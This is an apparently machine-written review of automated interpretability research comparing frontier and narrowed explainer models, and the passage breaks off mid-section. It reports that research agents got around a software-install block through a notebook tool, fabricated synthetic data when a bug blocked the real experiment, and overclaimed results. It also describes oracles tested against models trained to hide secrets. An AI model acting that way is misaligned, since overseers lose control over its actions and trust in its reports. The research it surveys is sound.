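# Replacing frontier models in interpretability work with fine-tuned, distilled or unlearned models

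## What the model inside an interpretability tool does, and why use a narrower one

Automated interpretability uses one AI model to explain the inner workings of another. Researchers turned to it because large language models have too many internal parts for people to inspect by hand. The model under study is called the target model. The language model that writes the explanations, or chooses which experiment to run next, is called the backbone of the tool. It is usually a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 or Claude.

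A general model used as the backbone of an interpretability tool can also write software, answer questions about virology and carry out long plans, but describing a neuron requires very little of this. Narrowing a model means changing its weights, size or training data so that it does fewer things well. Whether a narrowed model could replace the general one depends on whether it explains well enough and whether it is actually less dangerous, two questions that are easy to confuse.

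### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, and these lists are the model's activations. A neuron is a unit that produces one number per token. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) counts 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards.

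Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short description fits them. To get around this, researchers use sparse autoencoders, small networks with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the original activation from that list. Each entry in the list corresponds to a feature, a direction in activation space that ideally stands for one concept. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, worked with autoencoders of up to 262,000 features, of which fewer than 60 were typically active at once.

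EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models and tools, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad because it also covers a bus stop, and "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses "won't stop". The explainer, the model that writes the description, has to cover both phrases without including other uses of "stop".

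### The loop that began the field

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Much of the later work followed the same pattern. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the steps. Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 pieces of text through GPT-2 and kept the 20 that most activated a given neuron. GPT-4 received those texts, with the neuron's activation beside each token, and wrote a short description of the neuron. Another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, used only that description to predict the neuron's activation at each token of some text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, so a perfect prediction scores 1 and a useless one about 0.

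Correlation is a forgiving measure. As EleutherAI points out, a simulator that marks "stop" in every context can still score well, because the test texts come mostly from places where the feature is active. Bills and colleagues also had a stricter measure. They replaced the neuron's activations inside GPT-2 with the simulated ones and measured how far GPT-2's predictions of the next token moved. Call that shift D_sim, and call the shift from fixing the neuron at its average value D_mean. The score is then

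1 − D_sim / D_mean

which equals 1 if the swap changes nothing and 0 if the description is worth no more than the average. It costs a lot to compute, so the team mostly used correlation.

OpenAI published descriptions for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 but said that the vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000 scored 0.8 or higher, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. Stronger explainer models got higher scores, though GPT-4 still did worse than people. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked the descriptions with the highest confidence under GPT-4's scoring and found high error rates and little evidence that the neurons had the causal role described.

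The low scores were partly due to the neurons themselves, not only to GPT-4. When Bills and colleagues searched one layer for directions that were easy to explain, those directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. A better backbone cannot find a short description where none exists, so any comparison between backbones has to use the same neurons or features.

### Three jobs of rising difficulty

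Describing a feature from examples is the task researchers used GPT-4 for in 2023. It needs only one exchange, in which the model reads text and writes a sentence or two. The strongest models seem to have little advantage here. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored not much higher than those from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and that both were similar to a human's. They had not tuned their prompts for Claude, which may have lowered its score.

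Reading activations directly is harder because they are lists of numbers rather than text, and an ordinary language model has not been trained on such input. An activation reader takes one of these lists and describes it or answers questions about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the target model to do this. One turns an activation into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. An explanation counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that the explanations sometimes contain invented details and that the method produces hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. These readers are specialized, but when the target is a frontier model, the reader is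 a retrained frontier model too.

An interpretability agent has the most open-ended job. It forms a hypothesis about the target model, runs an experiment and revises the hypothesis. MAIA, an early example, used a version of GPT-4 that could process images. It had tools for finding, generating and editing pictures, and it ran experiments with them to work out what a neuron in a vision model responds to. The agent in *Automating Interpretability with Agents* does similar work on language features. It gathers examples, writes new ones that should and should not activate the feature, and uses steering (artificially strengthening the feature) to check for causal effects.

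*You and Your Research Agent*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, shows how open-ended such a task can be. Researchers gave an agent a genomics model called Evo 2, a sparse autoencoder and the genome of *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features. It found one linked to ribosomal RNA that human researchers had already reported. But Goodfire's agents were poor judges of their own results. Some generated synthetic data when a bug blocked the real experiment, and some mistook an obvious error for a breakthrough. A model doing this work needs coding ability, planning and a fair amount of scepticism, so it is much less obvious which capabilities could be safely removed.

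### Narrowing the weights and limiting the tools

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of a particular task. This makes the model better at that task, but it may keep most of what it could do before.

A LoRA adapter allows fine-tuning with fewer computing resources by keeping the original weights fixed and training only a small set of added ones. These form two thin matrices whose product is added to an existing weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter requires training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Removing the adapter restores the original model.

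Distillation trains a student model, often a much smaller one, to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. What the student learns depends heavily on which of the teacher's outputs developers train it on and on what it could already do.

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a chosen capability while keeping the rest. Developers assemble a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep. Researchers call it relearning when the capability comes back after a little more training.

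All of these change the model, but a developer can instead limit what the model can access. In *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, the developers gave the agent a few well-defined tools instead of a programming notebook with full access to the autoencoder. They did this to save money, but it also limits what else the agent can do. Such limits depend on the software around the model having no gaps. Goodfire saw agents that were blocked from installing software get around the block through the notebook tool, which the permission settings did not cover. A capability that is truly missing from the weights is missing whatever tools the model has, but it is hard to know that it is missing.

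### Reasons for a narrower backbone

The plainest reason to use a narrower model is cost. EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 and $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. Most of the drop from $200,000 came from cheaper scoring, which works with either model. Choi and colleagues reduced the cost to about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for all the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The abstract for *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, a workshop talk by Jacob Steinhardt, one of those colleagues and a co-founder of the research lab Transluce, says the method "is cheap, consisting of 8B-parameter open-weight models".

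Open weights also matter because the usual simulator requires the probability that the model gives to each possible activation level. Most companies do not disclose those probabilities, so Choi and colleagues could not use most closed models as simulators. A closed model can instead write out its predictions token by token, but Paulo and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $219,000 per 100,000 features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 70B, whose probabilities are available, could do the scoring in a single pass per text for $3,600.

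Reproducibility is another reason to use an open model. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that companies change their closed models and eventually retire them. On one test of recognizing prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 releases, and neither of those GPT-3.5 releases is still available. A downloaded copy of an open model does not change. Michaelov and colleagues mostly discuss models as objects of study, but the same problem affects a backbone, which is a measuring instrument. They accept closed models for proposing solutions that someone can verify. By that standard, a closed explainer would be acceptable if the simulator that scores it is open and fixed.

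Transluce's founders wrote that AI companies "cannot be the primary arbiters of their safety" because of their commercial interests, and that Transluce would release its tools openly. Steinhardt's essay *Oversight Assistants* proposes to "decouple" the ability to oversee AI from general ability, so that good safety work would not require a frontier model. The essay's main evidence is a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter explainer that beat GPT-4 at describing neurons. In an interview for AI2050's *Community Perspective*, Steinhardt said that with specialization, "a smaller model can still understand larger ones".

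Most of these are reasons to use a cheap open model, which can still be general. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) reports getting a general open model to interpret another model's raw weights on a laptop, the day after a paper on the same ability in frontier models drew wide attention. The case for removing abilities from the backbone depends on the safety argument.

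Less has been written about that argument. In the discussion under *Oversight Assistants*, someone who appears to be Steinhardt replies that overseers can be much smaller than frontier systems and so "are less likely to have weird emergent properties". This is a reasonable guess, but the reply includes no measurements. Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, raised a different concern in *Alignment MVP* in 2022, that a system useful for alignment research may be very close in design to one that speeds up AI progress in general, because the daily work is so similar. Leike also thought that the automation of machine learning research was probably coming anyway. His concern about similar designs applies much more to an agent that writes and runs experiments than to a model that writes one-line descriptions of neurons.

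Specialization can also create a danger. *Oversight Assistants* describes narrow models trained to search for inputs that make another model encourage self-harm or reinforce delusions, so these models are good at getting other models to misbehave.

### The case for a general one

OpenAI presented its dependence on GPT-4 as an advantage, because the approach "scales with the pace of AI development". Every new model is a better explainer, and interpretability researchers don't have to train it. Goodfire similarly expects many of its agents' bad habits to "go away as base models become more capable".

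Goodfire also values breadth of knowledge. Evo 2 behaves differently when it reaches the DNA sequences TAA, TAG and TGA. A machine learning specialist might see three arbitrary strings, but a model trained on some biology will recognize them as stop codons, which mark where a protein-coding sequence ends. This complicates any plan to remove biology from a backbone, because the knowledge that makes a model risky may also be what it needs to recognize a feature.

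Steinhardt argues in *Oversight Assistants* that if we wait for general models to improve, we will have superhuman oversight only once there are superhuman systems to oversee, "which is too late". Oversight tasks produce plenty of training data and their answers are often easy to check, so a specialized model could get ahead of general models at oversight. Transluce's plan still involves large models, however. *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes training on around a trillion tokens of recorded experiments, with models of up to about 100 billion parameters in the later stages. Its sample experiments also use a general model, Claude Opus 4.8, to generate test cases. In September, Steinhardt (2026) still presented this approach as a research direction in *Oversight Foundation Models*.

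Much of this disagreement is about things researchers can measure. A narrower backbone has to meet three requirements. First, it has to do the job well enough compared with a general model on the same task. A model that is good enough at describing features may well fail at running experiments. Second, it has to be weaker at dangerous tasks, which researchers must test directly because a low parameter count is little evidence of weakness. Third, it has to stay weak at those tasks after further training, which anyone can do once the weights are open.

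## Small models fine-tuned to describe neurons and features

Researchers have gone furthest in replacing a general model with a small one for the task of describing a neuron from example texts. The best-known attempt is Transluce's, from October 2024. Transluce had a general model write many candidate descriptions, kept the ones that scored best, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write descriptions like them.

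### How Transluce trained its explainer

Choi and colleagues wanted a description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They combined a million chat conversations with a large sample of web text and split the combined data into three equal parts, one for writing descriptions and two for testing them. Activations in this model can be positive or negative, so for each neuron they collected the texts with the most positive and most negative values and described the two directions separately. One neuron had high values on mentions of the east coast and low values on places such as Portland and Puget Sound.

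The first explainer was an ordinary GPT-4o-mini. Its prompt contained 10 to 20 of the texts that most activated the neuron, with the most activating words marked, and one worked example of a good description. The team sampled up to 50 descriptions at a time and varied the texts and the worked example to get different descriptions. A single attempt was unreliable. Five descriptions of one neuron scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The best listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", while the worst was "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation".

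Each score is a correlation over 25 texts that the explainer has not seen. Twenty of them are the texts that activate the neuron most in the second part of the data, and five are random. The simulator's predictions run from 0 to 10. Suppose that a neuron responds to deadlines and that one text has five tokens:

| | Papers | are | due | on | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
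| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 |

The true values average 3 and the simulated values average 2. For each token, the Pearson correlation multiplies the true value's distance from its average by the simulated value's distance from its own. It then adds up these products and divides by a term that keeps the result between −1 and 1:

r = Σ(aᵢ − 3)(sᵢ − 2) / √(Σ(aᵢ − 3)² × Σ(sᵢ − 2)²) = 38 / √(48 × 32) ≈ 0.97

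The simulator missed "on" and predicted values that were too low for "due" and "Friday", but the score is almost perfect because its predictions rise and fall with the real activations. The real pipeline computes the sums over every token of all 25 texts.

Bills and colleagues had prompted GPT-4 to simulate neuron activations. That was too slow for Transluce, which eventually had about 23 million descriptions to score, so the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to output a number from 0 to 10 at each token instead of predicting the next token. This training requires good descriptions, but the team needed a simulator to identify them, so they trained two simulators in sequence. They trained the first on about 2,100 neurons, pairing each text with a randomly chosen description regardless of quality. They then used it to rank the descriptions of another 2,000 neurons and trained the second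 simulator on the top-ranked descriptions. The second simulator did all the later scoring.

The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons. The fine-tuned model wrote 25 descriptions for each direction of every neuron, and the team added the best of each 25 to a public database. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the database entries for 8,000 neurons, a form of distillation.

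### What the pipeline achieved

On 100 random neurons, descriptions from the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for those from a human expert, a team member who had outscored three other annotators. The expert could see the simulator's score and revise, but made only about three attempts per neuron, while the model made 25. Because the simulator had trained on descriptions much like the model's, Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B as the simulator. The average scores fell to 0.38 for the model and 0.34 for the expert. The model did better on 65 of the 100 neurons, down from 75 with the original simulator.

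More samples gave better descriptions, with quickly diminishing returns. The average score of the best of k descriptions followed a power law that levels off, which has the form

s(k) = s_max − b·k^(−c)

A curve fitted to the first 25 samples correctly predicted the scores for 26 to 50. Fine-tuning raised the whole curve. GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning would need about 150 samples to match the fine-tuned version's score with 50.

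The 8-billion-parameter Llama explainer scored slightly higher than its teacher, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. A student can beat its teacher in this way because it is trained only on the best of the teacher's 25 attempts. The published comparison was with GPT-4o-mini, a much cheaper model than GPT-4, so it does not by itself support the stronger claim in *Oversight Assistants* that the small explainer beat GPT-4.

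The cost of $0.046 per neuron is also for GPT-4o-mini. It includes $15,951.40 for writing the descriptions in the database and $5,174 for running the simulator, divided across 458,752 neurons. At 50 descriptions per neuron, that is just under a tenth of a cent per description. It does not include training. Transluce used GPT-4o-mini for the database because it had too few GPUs to run the Llama explainer as quickly.

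### How much the explainer's size matters

Transluce fine-tuned its small model. Comparisons of models not fine-tuned for this task show how large a gap between small and large models the fine-tuning had to close. Paulo and colleagues scored descriptions in two ways that take less compute than simulation. In detection, a model reads a description and decides which whole texts should activate the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether the marked words in a text are the right ones. Guessing scores about 0.5 on both tests. Descriptions from Llama 3.1 8B had a median detection score of 0.70, compared with 0.74 for Llama 70B, 0.75 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.74 for a human. Scores varied much more between features than between these medians, with the middle half of the 8B model's scores running from 0.59 to 0.81.

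EleutherAI reported in July 2024 that open models were somewhat worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its cost estimates come to about 0.09 cents per feature with Llama 3.1 and 0.57 cents with Claude, over six times as much. In later tests by Paulo and colleagues, Claude scored only 0.01 higher on detection.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, tried a wider range of explainers and graded them on several measures:

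- Clarity is high if a model can use the description to write texts that activate the feature. If P is the chance that such a text activates the feature more than a random text does, clarity is |2P − 1|.
- Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural texts, comparing those that match the description with those that don't.
- Purity is high if the texts that activate the feature strongly are nearly all ones that match the description.

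| Explainer | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The 1B model often failed to answer in the right format. From 3B upward the gains are small, and a better prompt can help as much as a better model. When Puri and colleagues added 20 worked examples to a prompt that had none, clarity rose from 0.53 to 0.61, matching GPT-4o's score in the comparison of explainers. Choi and colleagues, however, had found that extra examples made descriptions worse. They suspected that the examples made the descriptions less varied, which matters when one keeps only the best of many attempts.

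Frontier models have improved since then, and the gap has widened again on some measures. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. They measured how often a language model could use each description to write text that activated the feature. For one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the default descriptions, written by GPT-4o-mini, scored 34%, while those from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 54% and 56%. In one layer of Gemma-2-27B, however, GPT-5 scored slightly below GPT-4o-mini.

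*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found a similar spread on the related task of explaining single weights. The share of weights counted as interpretable differed by up to about 30 percentage points depending on whether the explainer was GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, and stronger explainers found more. However, all three ranked the target models by interpretability in the same order. A weaker explainer can therefore be good enough for comparing models even if it misses many individual explanations.

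Some researchers still choose mid-sized open models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) had Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B each write descriptions and test the other's.

### What a description costs now

Prices depend at least as much on the method as on the model. The explainer in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) goes through four rounds of writing test texts, checking the activations and revising its description. This costs 34 times as much as a single attempt but still under a cent with GPT-4o-mini. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) includes scoring by GPT-5 mini in its price for a single description by GPT-5.2.

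| Pipeline | Explainer | Method | Cost per neuron or feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | Best of 25 in each direction | $0.046 |
| EleutherAI | Llama 3.1 | Single description | $0.0009 |
| EleutherAI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Single description | $0.0057 |
| *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* | GPT-4o-mini | Four rounds of revision | $0.006 |
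| *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* | Frontier models (projected) | Four rounds of revision | Under $0.13 |
| *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* | GPT-5.2 | Single description | $0.0235 |

Describing a thousand features at $0.13 each costs no more than $130, and few research groups would train a special model to save that much. Describing every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B at the same price could cost nearly $60,000, so a cheap explainer is most useful to someone who wants to describe all of a model's neurons or features.

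Researchers can often save money by describing fewer features. A single prompt activates about 4,200 features in the version of Llama-3.2-1B studied in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, and describing them all would cost about $98. Describing only the 100 that matter most to the model's answer costs $2.35.

### A score that favours broad descriptions

Transluce used the same simulator to select descriptions for training and to score the finished explainers. Any flaw in the scoring therefore affects both the explainers and the evidence that they are good. Choi and colleagues recognized one such risk, that a fine-tuned simulator could learn links between descriptions and activations that make no sense to a person.

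A more basic problem is the bias toward broad descriptions that EleutherAI had pointed out with its "stop" example. Suppose the deadline neuron were described as "words about time". On "Papers are due on Friday", this description could lead the simulator to make the same predictions as before and get the same score of 0.97. Now add "We met again last Friday", a text on which the neuron doesn't activate, and suppose the broad description leads the simulator to predict 6 for "last" and 4 for "Friday". The broad description's score over all ten tokens falls to 0.57. An accurate description, which leads the simulator to predict zero throughout the new text, still scores 0.97. But the broad description scores lower only if the test includes texts like this one, and five random texts will rarely include one if the concept is rare.

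In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) measured how often scoring methods fail to penalize descriptions that are too broad. They took neurons with known correct descriptions and randomly doubled the number of inputs each description covered, which should lower its score. Correlation scores fell for 99.9% of neurons when the test inputs were a uniform random sample, but for only 60% when half the inputs were those that activated the neuron most strongly and half were random. Transluce used an even larger share of strongly activating texts, 20 out of 25. It scores each token separately, so the tokens in each text that don't activate the neuron provide some check, but they don't show whether the neuron stays inactive in other contexts.

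FADE directly tests the Transluce database on 1,000 neurons from one layer. Puri and colleagues found many descriptions with high simulation scores but low purity, meaning that the neuron also responded strongly to texts that did not match the description. Among the top 10% of neurons by simulation score, clarity and responsiveness were barely better than in the whole sample, and purity was worse. Descriptions from the researchers' own simpler pipeline had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity.

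Puri and colleagues blame the fine-tuning, because Transluce had trained its explainer on descriptions that did well in simulation. That is plausible, but their comparison does not isolate the cause. They used FADE to help tune their own prompts, and they wrote and tested their descriptions on the same collection of text, which differed from Transluce's. An ordinary explainer working from Transluce's texts would have been a fairer comparison.

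Better test texts would fix part of the problem without a larger explainer. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes a harder test in which the texts that don't activate the feature do activate a similar one, so distinguishing the two sets of texts requires a precise description.

Chance is another source of error. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. In Pythia-160M, a small research model, the random choice of activating texts accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw of texts had no reliable overlap with the ten highest in another. Average scores over hundreds of features were much steadier, so they can still be used to compare explainers, but a high score for a single neuron is weaker evidence.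 Transluce's scores varied less, differing by only 0.04 on average between its two sets of test texts, possibly because it mostly used the texts that activated each neuron most strongly, which leaves less to chance.

### Learning from a general model's descriptions

GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model, wrote every description that Transluce's 8B explainer learned from, and the simulator could only choose among them. If none of GPT-4o-mini's descriptions of a neuron captured the right concept, the simulator had no good one to select.

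SAEExplainer relies less on its teacher. To build it, He and colleagues trained models of 8, 9 and 27 billion parameters to describe a feature from its direction instead of from example texts. The first training data were again descriptions by GPT-4o-mini. The explainer then wrote several descriptions of each new feature, and another language model wrote texts to match each description. The researchers measured how strongly the feature responded to those texts in the target model. They trained the explainer to prefer the description whose texts produced the stronger response, then repeated the process once with the improved explainer.

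On Llama-3.1-8B, the explainer trained only to copy GPT-4o-mini's descriptions did worst. The first round of feedback from the target model added 26 percentage points to the share of descriptions that led to activating text. In the layer where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56%, the finished 8B explainer scored 58%. In one layer of Gemma-2-27B, the 27B explainer scored 54% and Claude scored 44%. Fine-tuned models of these sizes can beat a general frontier model from late 2025, at least on this measure.

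The measure is close to what the explainer trained on, a weakness it shares with Transluce's pipeline, but it has the opposite bias. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that tests based on generated texts favour descriptions that are too narrow, because a narrow description is enough to produce a few texts that activate the feature. One of the winning SAEExplainer descriptions is a long list of items from the Dart programming language. It produced a very strong activation, but that does not show that the feature is inactive on everything else. The results are more reassuring on a separate test of whether descriptions match the feature's effect on the model's output, where SAEExplainer beat both frontier models in five of six layers.

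General models still supplied the first descriptions and the test texts for training. After training, the small explainer can write descriptions without them.

### What a feature does to the output

Top-activating texts show when a feature turns on but give little information about how it affects the model's output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that is active in sentences about business competition. When they strengthened it, the model produced more words about war. The feature connects the two topics by promoting phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but an explainer given only the business texts cannot identify this effect.

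Two proposed methods supply the missing information. One multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the target model uses to turn its final activations into words, which shows the words the feature promotes. The other strengthens the feature and records which words become more likely. In both cases, GPT-4o mini then writes a description from the list of words.

To test descriptions against outputs, Gur-Arieh and colleagues generated three sets of text, one with the feature strengthened and two with other features strengthened. A judge model had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Transluce's descriptions predicted which inputs activate a neuron better than any other method's, but they did worse than the output-based descriptions on the output test. Simulation measures how well a description predicts a neuron's activations, not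 its effect on outputs, so choosing the best of 25 descriptions had improved only the first.

The two kinds of description were similar for only 41 of 100 sampled features for which both had passed their tests. Combining the two kinds of information generally gave the best results. The word lists also take little compute to produce, since the first method needs only one matrix multiplication per feature. Some features had seemed dead because no text in the usual collections activated them. Texts based on the word lists activated 62% of these features in one part of Gemma-2 2B, but only 9% in another.

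A larger explainer would not have solved this problem, because it would have read the same one-sided evidence, but a small explainer may be able to use better evidence. Paulo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1 8B the words that became more likely when they strengthened a feature, and asked for a short summary. The summaries matched the features' effects better than shuffled summaries did, and many features that were hard to explain from their inputs were easy to explain from their outputs. One such feature promoted words about reputation, but the texts that activated it had no simple pattern. The same 8B model also scored the summaries, and the team did not report results for a larger explainer on this task.

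## Models trained to read activations directly

An explainer that works from example texts can describe what a neuron or feature usually responds to, but not what the target model was computing at a particular word in a conversation. Activation readers try to describe that computation from the activation itself.

### Putting an activation into a prompt

An activation from a middle layer has the same length as the list of numbers that represents each token when it enters the model, so researchers can write a prompt with a placeholder token and put the activation in its place. The model then continues the prompt as though the activation were one of the words.

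Two early methods, SelfIE and Patchscopes, used a model that had not been trained to read activations, usually a copy of the target model, with prompts such as "The name of the city is". LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, fine-tunes the copy to answer questions about activations. The researchers know the right answers because they know what instructions the target model was following.

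Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained LatentQA models on more varied data so that they could answer questions of any kind. Each oracle is a copy of the target model with a LoRA adapter. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, one placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle processes the prompt normally through its first two layers. At each placeholder, the software then adds the target's activation to the numbers already there:

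h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

h is the list of numbers at the placeholder, v is the activation from the target model, and ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths (the square root of the sum of the squared numbers). Dividing v by its own length keeps only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ makes it as long as h. For example, with two numbers instead of thousands, if h is (3, 4), with length 5, and v is (80, 60), with length 100, the formula shrinks v to (4, 3) and adds it to h, so h′ is (7, 7). This scaling lets one oracle accept activations of very different sizes, including the difference between two activations. Pan and colleagues had replaced the placeholder's numbers instead of adding to them, but when Karvonen and colleagues tried that, the activations grew too large during training.

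### Training an oracle and testing it on secrets

Karvonen and colleagues used three kinds of training data:

- Questions from LatentQA about the instructions a model was following, such as "What is the assistant's tone?"
- Yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification datasets, such as whether a statement is true.
- Context prediction, in which the oracle receives the activations for up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to produce up to 20 of the tokens just before or after them.

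About 600,000 of the million training examples were for context prediction, which can use any text. A small research group could afford the training, which took 10 hours on a single H100 GPU for an oracle based on Qwen3-8B and 90 GPU-hours on the newer H200 for one based on Llama-3.3-70B.

During training, the oracles received activations only from the original target models. The researchers then tested them on versions fine-tuned to conceal information. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, Llama-3.3-70B followed an encoded instruction without revealing it. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

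The remaining two tests used models with a hidden assumption that the user was a man or a woman, and models trained to give bad advice on subjects such as finance. On all four tests, the oracles matched or beat every other method that uses the model's internals. On three of the four, they matched or beat every other method of any kind, including simple ones such as making the model complete the sentence "The secret is". The earlier methods needed up to four steps, which researchers had tuned by hand for each task. The oracles needed only one question, although the team wrote two versions of it for each test and used the one that did better on separate prompts.

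Scores on these games depend heavily on how the secret-keeping model was trained. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) also used Taboo, and in its easiest setting an ordinary oracle for Qwen3-8B found the secret word 94% of the time. Those target models had trained only on the game. The models that Karvonen and colleagues tested were fine-tuned on data that was 90% ordinary chat, which makes the secret harder to find.

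Bersia and Gaintseva found that an oracle trained on a secret-keeping model's own activations read that model worst, although they had expected it to do best. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word scored 71%, and those trained on a model with the same word scored 35%. A simple classifier could still detect the word inside the oracle, so the oracle had received the information but did not report it. One possible reason is that traces of the word were present throughout training but were rarely relevant to the right answer, so the oracle learned to ignore them. Training an oracle only on the suspicious model can therefore keep it from reporting the information an auditor is looking for.

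### Vague and invented answers

The oracles did less well on tasks closer to real safety research. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked the published oracle for Qwen3-32B about that model's reasoning on problems in mathematics, physics and logic. A judge model classed 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. Specific answers were often wrong. On a problem about arranging plates, the oracle described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". Asked to predict the results of sums, it gave the same few numbers for every problem, whether the true answer was 138 or −8369. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle's answers don't show how certain it is, which makes wrong answers hard to spot.

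In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attributed much of the trouble to the training questions. LatentQA's questions ask for details of a long prompt that a single activation may not contain, so an oracle that has to answer them anyway learns to guess. The team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations.

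Bauer and colleagues measured the results on AObench, their own set of tests, where guessing scores 0. The new questions raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. They also trained the oracle on the target model's own writing instead of web pages, gave it activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength of the insertion. All four changes together brought the score to 0.435. The score for avoiding invented details first fell, probably because specific claims are easier to prove wrong, and then rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Bauer and colleagues still describe the gains in capability as marginal and say the main benefit is that the oracle is easier to use.

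Repeated sampling also helps. In a version of Taboo where the oracle was right 46.6% of the time, Bauer and colleagues asked each question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. The answers they kept were right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of all answers met this threshold.

The team also trained oracles on specific tasks and compared them with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, trained to answer one fixed question. The oracles often matched the probes but never clearly beat them. For a question that researchers can specify in advance, a probe is therefore about as accurate as an oracle. It is also a much narrower tool than any language model, because it cannot write text or code. Oracles are more useful for open questions, such as why a model has just abandoned a line of reasoning.

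### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle needs training questions with known answers, but nobody knows everything that an activation contains. The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic published in May 2026, avoids this problem because one model, the verbalizer, describes the activation in a few short paragraphs and another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild it from them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to reduce the average squared error,

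L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the verbalizer's description of it, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's output.

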